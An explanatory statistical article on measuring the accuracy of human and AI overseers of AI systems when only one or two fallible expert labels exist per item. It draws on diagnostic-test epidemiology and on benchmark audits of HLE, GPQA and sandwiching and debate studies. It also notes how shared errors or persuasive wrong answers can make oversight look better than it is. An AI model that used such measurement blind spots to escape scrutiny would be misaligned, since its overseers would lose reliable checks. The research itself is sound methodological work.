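# Estimating expert and overseer accuracy when each item has only one or two expert labels

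## Why do one or two labels per item not show who is accurate?

In AI safety research, oversight means checking an AI system's output and catching problems in it. The overseer may be a person, a person with an AI assistant, or a second AI model. To measure an overseer's accuracy, researchers ask it to judge an AI system's answers to a set of questions, then compare its judgements with an expert's, which they treat as the truth. But experts also make mistakes, and their time is expensive, so most items are judged by only one expert, or at best two. Researchers can therefore see where the overseer and the experts agree and disagree, but they have no answer key to check either against.

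Epidemiologists were working on this problem by the 1960s, because they often had to evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older test that also made errors. Much of the statistics that AI researchers now use for the problem comes from them. In AI, the judge may be a person or a language model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which human raters checked sentences for factual accuracy while looking at various parts of an AI system's evidence and reasoning. *Confirmation bias* (2025) deals with people who judge the output of an AI system that is usually but not always right. Using a language model as the overseer is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

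### Terms

An item is a question and an AI's answer to it. An expert label is an expert's judgement that the answer is correct or incorrect, and it may be wrong. An overseer verdict is the judgement of the same item by the overseer whose accuracy we want to estimate. Both experts and overseers are called raters. The base rate, known in medicine as prevalence, is the share of items whose AI answer is truly correct.

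A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a rater tends to reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones. Sensitivity is the probability that a rater says "correct" when the answer is correct. Specificity is the probability that a rater says "incorrect" when the answer is incorrect. Low specificity is usually the bigger concern in an overseer, because such an overseer accepts many incorrect answers. Youden's index, written J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect rater has a J of one, and a rater who guesses without reading the answers has a J of zero, even if they say "correct" nine times out of ten (0.9 + 0.1 − 1).

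Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an example of why the distinction matters. They had language models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark whose questions come with images, GPT-5.5 judged 70.0% of the answers correctly. Its sensitivity was 0.844, but it accepted 40.2% of the wrong answers, so its specificity was 0.598 and its J only 0.442. They warn that a judge who accepts most answers can look accurate simply because most answers are right. They could calculate these figures because the benchmark has an answer key. Without a key, expert labels have to serve as the reference for which answers are right.

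### Scoring the overseer against the expert

Take an invented test with 1,000 items, one expert label and one overseer verdict on each.

**Table A**

| | Overseer: "correct" | Overseer: "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: "correct" | 585 | 165 | 750 |
| Expert: "incorrect" | 115 | 135 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The usual approach is to treat the expert label as the truth. The overseer accepted 585 of the 750 answers that the expert called correct, a sensitivity of 0.78. It rejected 135 of the 250 that the expert called incorrect, a specificity of 0.54. On these figures, the overseer misses nearly half of the incorrect answers, so few people would want to rely on it.

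Researchers often openly assume that human labels are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that human disagreement is absent or that some fixed protocol resolves it. This suits their aim of estimating accuracy with respect to human judgement, but it becomes a problem when a reader takes the result as a measure of correctness. Choi and colleagues list noise in human labels among the things their study does not fully model. In medicine, Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, note the temptation to assume that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always accurate, at least compared with those of junior students.

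Now suppose that the expert does err and that 800 of the 1,000 answers are truly correct. Suppose also that the expert has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the overseer has 0.80 and 0.70, and the two make their mistakes independently of each other. Of the 800 correct answers, both raters accept 800 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 576, the expert alone accepts 144, the overseer alone accepts 64, and both reject 16. Of the 200 incorrect answers, both accept 200 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 9, the expert alone accepts 21, the overseer alone accepts 51, and both reject 119. The totals are 585, 165, 115, and 135, which match Table A exactly.

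In this world the overseer's true specificity is 0.70, but the score against the expert was 0.54. The gap comes from the 115 items that the overseer accepted and the expert rejected. The score counts all 115 as the overseer's errors, but only 51 are bad answers. The other 64 are good answers that the expert wrongly rejected. The sensitivity estimate is closer to the truth (0.78 against 0.80) because the expert wrongly accepts only 30 answers.

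According to Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), an analyst who ignores the standard test's false negatives will overestimate the new test's false positive rate, and one who ignores the standard test's false positives will overestimate the new test's false negative rate. They cite a 1971 study in which researchers scored a computer's diagnoses of lung disease against a physician's. Because the researchers assumed the physician was right, they overestimated the computer's error rates. The rule depends on the two raters making mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, the analysis can underestimate the overseer's error rate instead.

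### Three accounts of the same table

Table A doesn't show how large the expert's errors are, so the analyst can't correct for them from the table alone. At least three quite different situations could produce the same table.

| Account | Base rate | Expert sensitivity / specificity | Overseer sensitivity / specificity | Truly correct answers among the 585 / 165 / 115 / 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
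| Both raters err | 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 576 / 144 / 64 / 16 |
| The expert is perfect | 0.75 | 1 / 1 | 0.78 / 0.54 | 585 / 165 / 0 / 0 |
| The overseer is perfect | 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 1 / 1 | 585 / 0 / 115 / 0 |

If the expert is perfect, the arithmetic is the same as in the scoring exercise above. 750 answers are correct, and the overseer accepts 585 of them (0.78) and catches 135 of the 250 bad ones (0.54). If the overseer is perfect instead, 700 answers are correct, and the expert accepts 585 of them (0.84) and catches 135 of the 300 bad ones (0.45). Scoring against the expert's labels would therefore give an overseer who never makes a mistake the same 0.78 and 0.54 as a rather poor one.

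The last column of the table shows what the accounts disagree about. The four counts are the same throughout. What differs is how many truly correct answers lie behind each count, and nobody observed that. Statisticians call a model of this kind a latent class model: it treats the truth about each item as unobserved and explains the raters' judgements by it. Each cell of Table A is then a mixture of items with correct answers and items with incorrect ones, in unknown proportions. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* writes out the four equations for two medical tests, one per cell. The share of items that both raters accept, for instance, is

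base rate × (expert sensitivity × overseer sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − expert specificity) × (1 − overseer specificity).

The trade-off is easier to see after a little rearranging. The expert accepts 75% of the items and the overseer 70%. If their judgements had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the items. In fact both accept 58.5%. The excess is 6 percentage points, and under independent errors it always equals

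base rate × (1 − base rate) × expert's J × overseer's J.

With two erring raters, the product is 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.06. With a perfect expert it is 0.75 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.32 = 0.06, and with a perfect overseer it is 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.286 × 1 = 0.06. The raters' agreement determines only this product, so it can't show which of the two is more accurate. Endless combinations between these cases also fit. For example, Table A can also come from an expert with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.90, an overseer with sensitivity 0.79 and specificity 0.60, and a base rate of 0.76.

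More items of the same kind would not help. Sampling error on the 58.5% is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 items and about 0.16 with 100,000. The shares in the table would become more precise, but every account above would still fit them exactly. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for it, so the overseer's specificity is not identified here. In *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010) make the same point about planning medical studies with an imperfect test, where even an infinite sample is sometimes not enough.

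The problem can be much worse in real data than in the invented table. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, reanalysed a survey of 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Stool examination found the parasite *Strongyloides* in 24.7% of them, and a blood test found signs of it in 77.2%. The result depends largely on which test an analyst treats as the gold standard. The blood test has a specificity of 0.29 when judged against the stool examination, and the stool examination has a sensitivity of 0.30 when judged against the blood test.

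Reporting how often the raters agree, instead of how accurate they are, does not help either. In Table A they agree on 72% of the items, and Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects the agreement rate for chance, is 0.30. Both figures depend only on the table, so they are the same in all three accounts. Walter and Irwig point out that kappa also tends to fall when the base rate is very high or very low, even if the raters are as good as before. For the two erring raters in the example, kappa would be 0.38 at a base rate of 0.50 and 0.12 at a base rate of 0.95. A test of overseers on a strong AI system, which is nearly always right, would therefore show a low kappa for reasons that have little to do with the overseers.

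### Counting unknowns

Walter and Irwig explain the difficulty by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of free numbers in the data, which statisticians call degrees of freedom. The unknowns are the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters can produce four patterns of judgement, but the four counts must add up to the number of items, so only three of them are free.

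| Design | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 3 |
| Two raters | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters | 7 | 7 |
| Two raters, two groups of items | 6 | 6 |

With one rater, we observe only the share of answers that the rater accepts. An expert who accepts 75% of them may be perfectly accurate, with a base rate (the share of answers that are correct) of 0.75, or may be guessing, whatever the base rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) addresses the same problem for AI judges, where the share of answers that the judge accepts is in general a biased estimate of a model's accuracy, and correcting it requires human-labelled data. If the human labels are uncertain, the corrected estimate is uncertain too.

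With a second rater, the 6 points of excess agreement in Table A show that neither rater is purely guessing, as long as their errors are independent, because a J of zero for either would make the product zero. But there are still two more unknowns than numbers to estimate them from, so the analyst needs further assumptions. One option is to assume the expert is perfect, which fixes the expert's sensitivity and specificity at one and leaves three unknowns for the three numbers. Walter and Irwig list other choices from the medical literature, such as assuming that neither test ever gives a false positive, or that both tests have the same single probability of being right. Joseph and colleagues object that typically none of these quantities is known, so the choice of which ones to fix "is often quite arbitrary". They prefer to give each quantity a prior, a probability distribution that describes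 what is believed about it before anyone sees the data.

Adding a third rater gives seven numbers from the data for seven unknowns. Two expert labels and an overseer verdict on every item make three raters. If there are no overseer verdicts, or if an analyst merges the two expert labels into one consensus label before comparing it with the overseer's verdict, there are only two raters, which gives three numbers for five unknowns.

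Using two groups of items also gives as many free numbers as unknowns. A group is a subset of the items, such as a subject area or difficulty level, with its own base rate; in medicine it is called a population. Each group has its own table with three free numbers. This design, from Hui and Walter, works only if each rater's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. Otherwise, each new group adds five unknowns but only three free numbers, so adding groups does not help.

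### Why matching counts are not enough

A model can be identified only if the data supply at least as many free numbers as there are unknowns, but meeting this condition does not guarantee that it is identified. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, say people commonly believe that it does, and note that the statistician Leo Goodman had shown this to be false in 1974.

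Splitting the 1,000 items of Table A at random into two halves gives two tables, with six numbers for six unknowns. But both halves have the same base rate, so apart from sampling noise the second table repeats the first, and all three accounts still fit. This is why Hui and Walter require the base rates to differ. A third rater who guesses doesn't help either, because the guesser's labels add numbers but no information about the truth. The accuracies of the other two raters are as hard to separate as before.

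The count also assumes conditional independence, meaning that the raters err independently once the truth is given. Among the answers that are truly correct, knowing that the expert misjudged an item does not change the probability that the overseer misjudged it, and the same holds among the incorrect answers. Two good raters still agree often because both follow the truth, but under this assumption nothing else links their judgements.

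The assumption is sometimes sound for medical tests. Hui and Walter think it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, also find it hard to defend unless the tests rest on different biology. It is harder to justify for people who read the same text. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misjudge the same patients, and everyone to have trouble with borderline cases. An expert and an overseer who read the same fluent, well-referenced wrong answer may both accept it.

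Another account of Table A shows how much this can matter. It keeps the base rate at 0.80 and the expert at 0.90 and 0.85, but the overseer is worthless. It accepts 70% of both correct and incorrect answers, so its J is zero. However, it shares nearly all of the expert's mistakes. It rejects 76 of the 80 good answers that the expert wrongly rejects, and accepts 29 of the 30 bad answers that the expert wrongly accepts.

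| | Both accept | Expert only | Overseer only | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 correct answers | 556 | 164 | 4 | 76 |
| 200 incorrect answers | 29 | 1 | 111 | 59 |
| Total | 585 | 165 | 115 | 135 |

The totals are the same as in Table A. The example is extreme, but it shows that if errors can be shared, the same 1,000 items are compatible with either a perfect overseer or a useless one. Shared errors among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones add two unknowns, which makes seven unknowns against three known quantities. Some recent work tries to weaken the assumption that errors are independent instead of dropping it. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) lets AI-generated labels share sources of error, provided that observed features of the input, such as its length, language or writing style, capture those sources. This seems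 sensible, though it helps only with causes of error that have been measured.

One ambiguity remains even when the counts match, the groups differ and the errors are independent. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the hidden truth turns any solution into a mirror solution that fits the data equally well. For the account with two erring raters, the mirror solution has a base rate of 0.20, an expert with a sensitivity of 0.15 and a specificity of 0.10, and an overseer with 0.30 and 0.20. Most answers are then wrong, and both raters get most items backwards. More data cannot rule out the mirror solution, so Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test beats chance (J above zero). This assumption is mild for an expert but would be less safe for an overseer, whom a set of persuasive wrong answers could push below chance. It has to hold for only one of them, because the excess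 agreement in Table A is positive, which means both J values have the same sign and the overseer beats chance if the expert does.

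## What expert labels do oversight datasets carry, and how often are they wrong?

In many tests of AI oversight, an expert writes an answer key in advance, and researchers label an AI answer "correct" if it matches the key. No expert looks at the AI's answers. The key is an expert's judgement and may be wrong, so it counts as one rater. Whether other experts count as a second rater depends on what they saw before giving their opinion.

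### One key and an overseer

Early sandwiching experiments had only one answer key per question. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to study AI systems that are better at a task than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the system without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea but used existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model much weaker than today's. The questions came from MMLU, which contains exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long stories. Five people worked on each dataset, and the researchers dropped one from each group who did far better than the others without help. That left four overseer verdicts and one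 key for each of 100 questions.

Four overseers and an answer key make five raters, enough to estimate everyone's accuracy if their errors were independent, but the results suggest they weren't. On MMLU, participants with the model's help matched the key 75.4% of the time on average, and a confidence-weighted vote of all four matched it 78.0% of the time. If four people were each right 75.4% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, even a simple vote would be right about 92% of the time (with wrong answers spread evenly over the other options and ties broken at random). The participants had all questioned the same model and may have believed the same false claims. Hard questions and errors in the key would also make the vote match the key less often.

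Bowman and colleagues compared these scores with expert accuracies of 90.0% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure was the dataset creators' guess at what a committee of experts would achieve, and nobody had measured it. The QuALITY figure came from readers without a time limit, scored against the dataset's own answers.

Debate experiments have used answer keys in the same way. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the experts were models that could read a QuALITY story, and the judges were people who had not read it. The judges matched the key on 88% of the questions, compared with 60% without a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses models as the experts, on 620 questions from three difficult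 benchmarks, so the human expertise comes entirely from the benchmarks' keys.

Later sandwiching studies differ in what they use as a reference. *Confirmation bias* describes two follow-ups to the 2022 experiment, the second with more committed participants and unrestricted internet search. Neither found an overall benefit from the assistance it tested. Imperfect labels make small benefits harder to detect. If the labels are wrong 10% of the time in both directions, independently of the overseer, a true gain of five percentage points is measured as four. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies people who direct an AI system to write software, and proposes comparing the result under non-expert supervision with the result under expert supervision. This measures a gap in quality but doesn't yield two judgements of the same item, so it can't provide data for a table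 like Table A.

Sometimes an expert can judge only part of a question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, send each multiple-choice question to one randomly chosen specialist, who says whether the option in their field is correct. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Most of the labels therefore only exclude one option. If there are K options and the AI avoids the excluded one in a fraction q of these cases, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and a q of 0.95, the estimate is 0.85, and an error of one percentage point in q changes it by three points. At this accuracy, the method needs about 3.4 such labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. It also assumes that the specialists are right.

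### Reviewers who see the first expert's answer

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions and gave each one an answer key and a worked solution (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). One to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question and sent comments to its author, who could revise it. In another round, reviewers who could read the earlier feedback picked the best questions, and the organisers gave final approval.

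HLE has one expert rater per question, its author, because the reviewers didn't have to solve the questions. They were asked to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, and they could stop there if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. They mostly scored questions on difficulty and suitability.

A reviewer who sees the author's solution and approves nearly everything will almost always agree with the author, whether or not the author is right. Counting this reviewer as a separate rater would bias the accuracy estimates. A latent class model that assumes independent errors would treat the agreement as evidence that both are accurate, and would count the author's mistakes as the overseer's errors. A careful reviewer can improve the key, but the reviewed key still provides only one label per item.

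*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked HLE much more thoroughly. Outside experts judged the question, answer and solution of each item separately, and several language models made eight attempts at each question. Staff experts then used all this evidence to decide on each item. When an item was faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and staff experts chose between them or combined them. The two teams' proposals might have served as independent expert labels, but anyone scoring an AI against the finished benchmark uses a single adjudicated answer key.

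*WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics for wireless communication, describes its screening records in unusual detail. Five specialists, all PhD students or postdocs, gave 9,222 scores to 5,205 candidate questions, about 1.8 per question. In 168 cases a specialist scored the same question more than once, and in 74 of those the scores conflicted. Some of these 74 questions may have been revised between scores. The paper cautions that the records don't establish high reliability between raters. The specialists were also judging whether to include a question in the benchmark, not whether an AI's answer to it was correct.

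### Experts who judge independently

GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, comes closer to having separate expert labels. Rein and colleagues had a specialist write each question and its answer key. A second specialist in the field answered the question without seeing the key and commented on it. The writer could then revise it, and a third specialist answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried to answer it, with access to the web. Researchers can therefore compare an overseer's verdict on an AI answer with the key and two expert answers. The third specialist's answer is the most independent label, because the key may have changed in response to the second specialist's comments.

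GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 GPQA questions, consists of questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts did not. The experts' agreement mostly results from this selection, so it can't be used to estimate how often they err.

Two studies from 2026 collected independent human labels on a small scale. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a professional annotation team and a non-expert, who was the first author of the work under test, each labelled 90 items from abstracts alone. Five language models also judged the items. If we treat the professional team as the expert, each item has one expert label and six possible overseers. The team's agreement coefficient was only 0.17 with the non-expert and ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 with the models.

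*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) asked 19 experts to judge simulated conversations between people and AI systems. On four of its 18 measures, four or five experts rated each conversation. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 44.4% to 73.3% of the time, depending on the measure, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538. Each of these measures had nine conversations, so only 36 items have repeated labels. Judging from the number of assessments, the other 14 measures had about one expert each.

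| Dataset or study | Expert labels per item | Independent? | Overseer verdicts | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (2023) | Writer's key and two expert answers | Mostly; the writer can revise after the first answer | Three non-expert answers | 448 in the main set |
| HLE, Phan and colleagues | Writer's key; reviewers see it | No | None | 2,500 |
| HLE-Verified, Zhai and colleagues | One adjudicated key | No | None | 1,811 certified, 689 uncertain |
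| *WirelessMathBench-XL* | About 1.8 screening scores | Not established | None | 5,205 screened, 4,027 released |
| Bowman and colleagues | Existing key | Only one label | Four people | 100 per dataset |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Existing key | Only one label | Judge's decision | 620 |
| *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* | One from a professional team | Yes, from the non-expert's label | One non-expert and five models | 90 |
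| *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* | Four or five on four measures, about one on the rest | Yes | The benchmark's own classification | 36 and 126 |

Datasets with thousands of items have only one answer key, while those with several independent expert labels per item are small. GPQA falls between the two. An analyst who wants three raters usually has to pay for another expert label, and a later section covers how much that label adds.

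### How often are experts and keys wrong?

GPQA provides the most direct measurement of individual experts. Rein and colleagues found that its expert validators matched the question writer's answer on 65% of the questions, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the validators recognised in retrospect. Non-experts matched it on 34%, despite spending over half an hour per question on average. These 2023 figures describe people, so newer AI models don't make them obsolete. They are limited as estimates of expert accuracy because a validator who answers correctly counts as wrong when the writer's answer is wrong, and because choosing among four options is a different task from judging one answer that an AI has already explained.

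The published figures for HLE measure how often experts disagree with its answer key. Phan and colleagues had experts at American universities check a sample of 200 questions and gave the question writers a chance to reply. They removed or revised the kinds of question that had caused problems, then checked another 200. The experts still disagreed with the key on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, with a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, disagreement was about 18%, and it rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

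FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, got a higher figure for chemistry and biology by combining human review with AI analysis (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions, and that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers, supported about 50%, and left about 20% open to interpretation. A conflict with one published paper doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since papers also contain errors. Phan and colleagues' estimate ranges from 18% to 25%, depending on the rule for settling disagreements.

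Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 of HLE's 2,500 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs affected only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, so the 46% of items repaired is not the share with wrong keys. The share of items with a changed question or answer can be estimated roughly from model scores. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.04 percentage points on those items and by 9.95 points on all text-only items. If the other items contributed nothing to the rise, the changed ones made up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the text-only items. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in their table and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the text-only items therefore had a question or key that the researchers thought needed changing. This includes items with ambiguous wording or faulty notation, so it is not an error rate for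 the experts' answers alone.

Wrong keys affect sensitivity much more than specificity. Suppose that 15% of the keys to five-option questions are wrong, regardless of whether the AI answers correctly. If the AI correctly answers a question with a wrong key, its answer is labeled "incorrect". If it answers incorrectly, its answer is labeled "correct" only if it picked the same wrong option as the key, which would happen one time in four if it picked at random. Treated as a rater, the key therefore has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.96. With free-form answers, its specificity would be higher still, unless the AI and the question's author shared a misconception. Zhai and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On the items they changed, models scored between 8% and 20% against the original keys and between 43% and 52% after the revision. An overseer who had accepted the correct answers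 that the original keys marked wrong would have looked too lenient, like the overseer in Table A.

Other benchmarks show faults that have even less to do with expert judgement. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) addressed errors in 42% of the problems in Epoch's advanced mathematics benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, uses automated tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI's February 2026 audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. Because the 59.4% figure measures faults in test code, it should not be used as the error rate of a programmer who reads a solution.

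The way researchers select questions can also raise the error rate. HLE accepted only questions that leading models failed to answer. A question with a wrong key is more likely to pass this filter, because a model that answers correctly won't match the key. If, for example, five of 100 submissions had wrong keys and models solved 80% of the sound ones, the filter would keep 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones, raising the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21% before any human review. Ríos also traces HLE's high error rate to how it selected questions. HLE's error rate may therefore be far too high to use as a prior for an ordinary set of questions written by equally good experts.

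FutureHouse used its own AI agent in its audit, and Zhai and colleagues used language models to find suspicious items. Human experts took part in both audits, but they may have overlooked errors that the models also missed. If the overseer is also a language model, its errors may coincide with those left in the key, which makes the independence assumption harder to defend.

### Items with no single right answer

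Expert accuracy makes sense only if each AI answer is either correct or incorrect. Some HLE questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and Phan and colleagues had to explain this to reviewers so they wouldn't look for a perfect answer. The problem is more obvious when people judge style or helpfulness. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) cites an agreement rate of 80% among more than 5,000 human judgements in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark that includes tasks such as role-playing.

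Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate if more than one rating can be correct. They distinguish three reasons why people's ratings differ: people may interpret the item differently, they may slip, or they may find two answers reasonable but have to pick one. In their model, the distribution of observed labels on an item is

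O = F × E × θ,

where θ is the distribution of people's considered opinions, E contains the probabilities of slips, and F describes how people choose when they find several answers reasonable.

F alone can decide the majority label, even when raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose that 30% of raters think only "yes" is reasonable, 20% think only "no" is, 50% would accept either, and nobody makes a mistake. If the raters who would accept either say "yes" 80% of the time, 70% of all labels are "yes". If they say it 20% of the time, only 40% are, and the majority label is "no". When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments, choosing a judge the usual way led to one that performed 34% worse than the one chosen with their method.

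Sensitivity and specificity have no clear meaning for an item with more than one defensible label, because there is no single truth for the rater to get right. A latent class model would still put the item in one of two classes and treat differences of opinion as errors. Suppose two experts label 1,000 items, 200 of which have two defensible labels. If both experts are always right about the other 800 and choose at random between the two labels on the 200, they will disagree on about 100 items. An analyst who assumes that errors are independent and that both experts have the same error rate would estimate that rate at about 5%, although neither expert made a mistake.

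However, this does not explain all disagreement. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that settled the question. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, the low agreement seems to come partly from instructions that did not say how sceptical a reader should be before calling a question "substantially resolved". More precise instructions might fix that without changing the items or the experts.

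Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. Analysts can then separate items where experts see two defensible answers from items where experts contradict each other. Excluding the items with two defensible answers makes accuracy well defined again, but only for clear-cut items, where experts and overseers probably both do better than usual.

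## What can be concluded without estimating the expert's accuracy?

Even when every item has a single right answer, Table A is compatible with both a perfect overseer and a useless one. But without estimating the expert's accuracy, an analyst can still put limits on the overseer's accuracy and sometimes tell which of two overseers is better.

### Limits that allow for shared errors

Suppose an analyst is willing to assume that the expert mislabels at most a share e of the items. The overseer's accuracy, meaning the share of items it judges correctly, then lies within e of the rate at which it agrees with the expert. Because there are only two possible judgements, an overseer who agrees with a wrong label is wrong, and one who disagrees with a wrong label is right. So

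overseer accuracy = agreement rate − share of items where both are wrong + share where only the expert is wrong.

The last two terms add up to the expert's error rate, e, so they can change the result by at most e in either direction, however the errors are related.

The agreement rate in Table A is 0.72. In the account with two erring raters, the expert mislabels 110 of the 1,000 items, so e is 0.11 and the overseer's accuracy must lie between 0.61 and 0.83. The overseer in that account repeats 25 of the expert's errors and avoids the other 85, so its accuracy is 0.72 − 0.025 + 0.085 = 0.78. The worthless overseer who shares nearly all of the expert's mistakes repeats 105 and avoids five, so its accuracy is 0.62. If e were 0.154, the rate at which experts disputed the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, the range would widen to between 0.57 and 0.87.

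These limits don't rule out an overseer who accepts every answer. When 80% of the answers are correct, that overseer has an accuracy of 0.80, well inside the range. To rule that overseer out, the analyst needs limits on sensitivity and specificity, which require separate assumptions about how often the expert rejects correct answers and accepts incorrect ones.

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible limits on the overseer's accuracy when the expert's sensitivity and specificity are known but the two raters may share errors in any way. This approach, called partial identification, narrows a quantity to a range instead of a single value. If the expert's sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.85, the base rate in Table A must be 0.80, the only value at which this expert would accept 750 items. The expert then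 wrongly accepts 30 answers and wrongly rejects 80. At most 30 of the 585 answers that both raters accept can be incorrect, so the overseer accepts at least 555 correct answers. At most 80 of the 115 answers that only the overseer accepts can be correct, so it accepts at most 665 correct answers. Since there are 800 correct answers in total, the overseer's sensitivity is between 0.69 and 0.83.

The sensitivity determines the specificity, because the overseer accepts 700 answers in total. If 555 of them are correct, 145 are incorrect, and the overseer has rejected 55 of the 200 incorrect answers. If 665 are correct, it has rejected 165. Its specificity therefore lies between 0.275 and 0.825, and its J between −0.03 and 0.66. Because the range for J includes zero, even someone who knows the expert's accuracy exactly can't conclude that this overseer is better than guessing.

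Obradović also covers a reference whose accuracy is known only approximately. The analyst works out the range for every plausible pair of sensitivity and specificity values, then combines the ranges. If the expert's sensitivity could be from 0.85 to 0.95 and the specificity from 0.80 to 0.90, the overseer's specificity in Table A could be from 0.04 to 1. The range for the overseer's sensitivity widens much less, to roughly 0.65 to 0.85, because there are many more correct answers than incorrect ones.

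An assumption about shared errors can narrow the range. Obradović says a test has a "tendency to wrongly agree" if, when the reference errs, the test is at least as likely to make the same error as to avoid it. If this holds for both correct and incorrect answers, the overseer's accuracy can't exceed its agreement rate with the expert. In Table A its sensitivity is then at most 0.76 and its specificity at most 0.55. The assumption is much stronger than saying the raters share some errors. It rules out the account with independent errors, in which the overseer repeats only 16 of the expert's 80 wrongful rejections.

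Sometimes there is a physical reason to expect a test and its reference to miss the same cases. In the study submitted for its US authorisation, the rapid COVID-19 test BinaxNOW appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with laboratory PCR tests. But PCR itself misses infections when the swabbed part of the body contains no virus, and a rapid test that uses a swab from the same place will probably miss them too. Assuming that PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimated that the rapid test really missed between 20% and 23.9%. The 15.4% figure was below this range, so it made the test look more accurate than it could have been.

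*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) uses similar limits for classifiers trained without true labels. It relies on Fréchet bounds, which limit how often two events can coincide given how often each happens. The resulting estimates are often good enough to choose between models.

All these limits need some outside information about accuracy. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without it, a panel of language models provides no information about the base rate if the models' errors may be related in any way. The panel could produce the same mix of judgements on correct answers as on incorrect ones, and then every base rate from zero to one would fit the observed judgements. Adding raters doesn't help, and neither does assuming that they accept correct answers at least as often as incorrect ones, because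 the two rates could still be equal.

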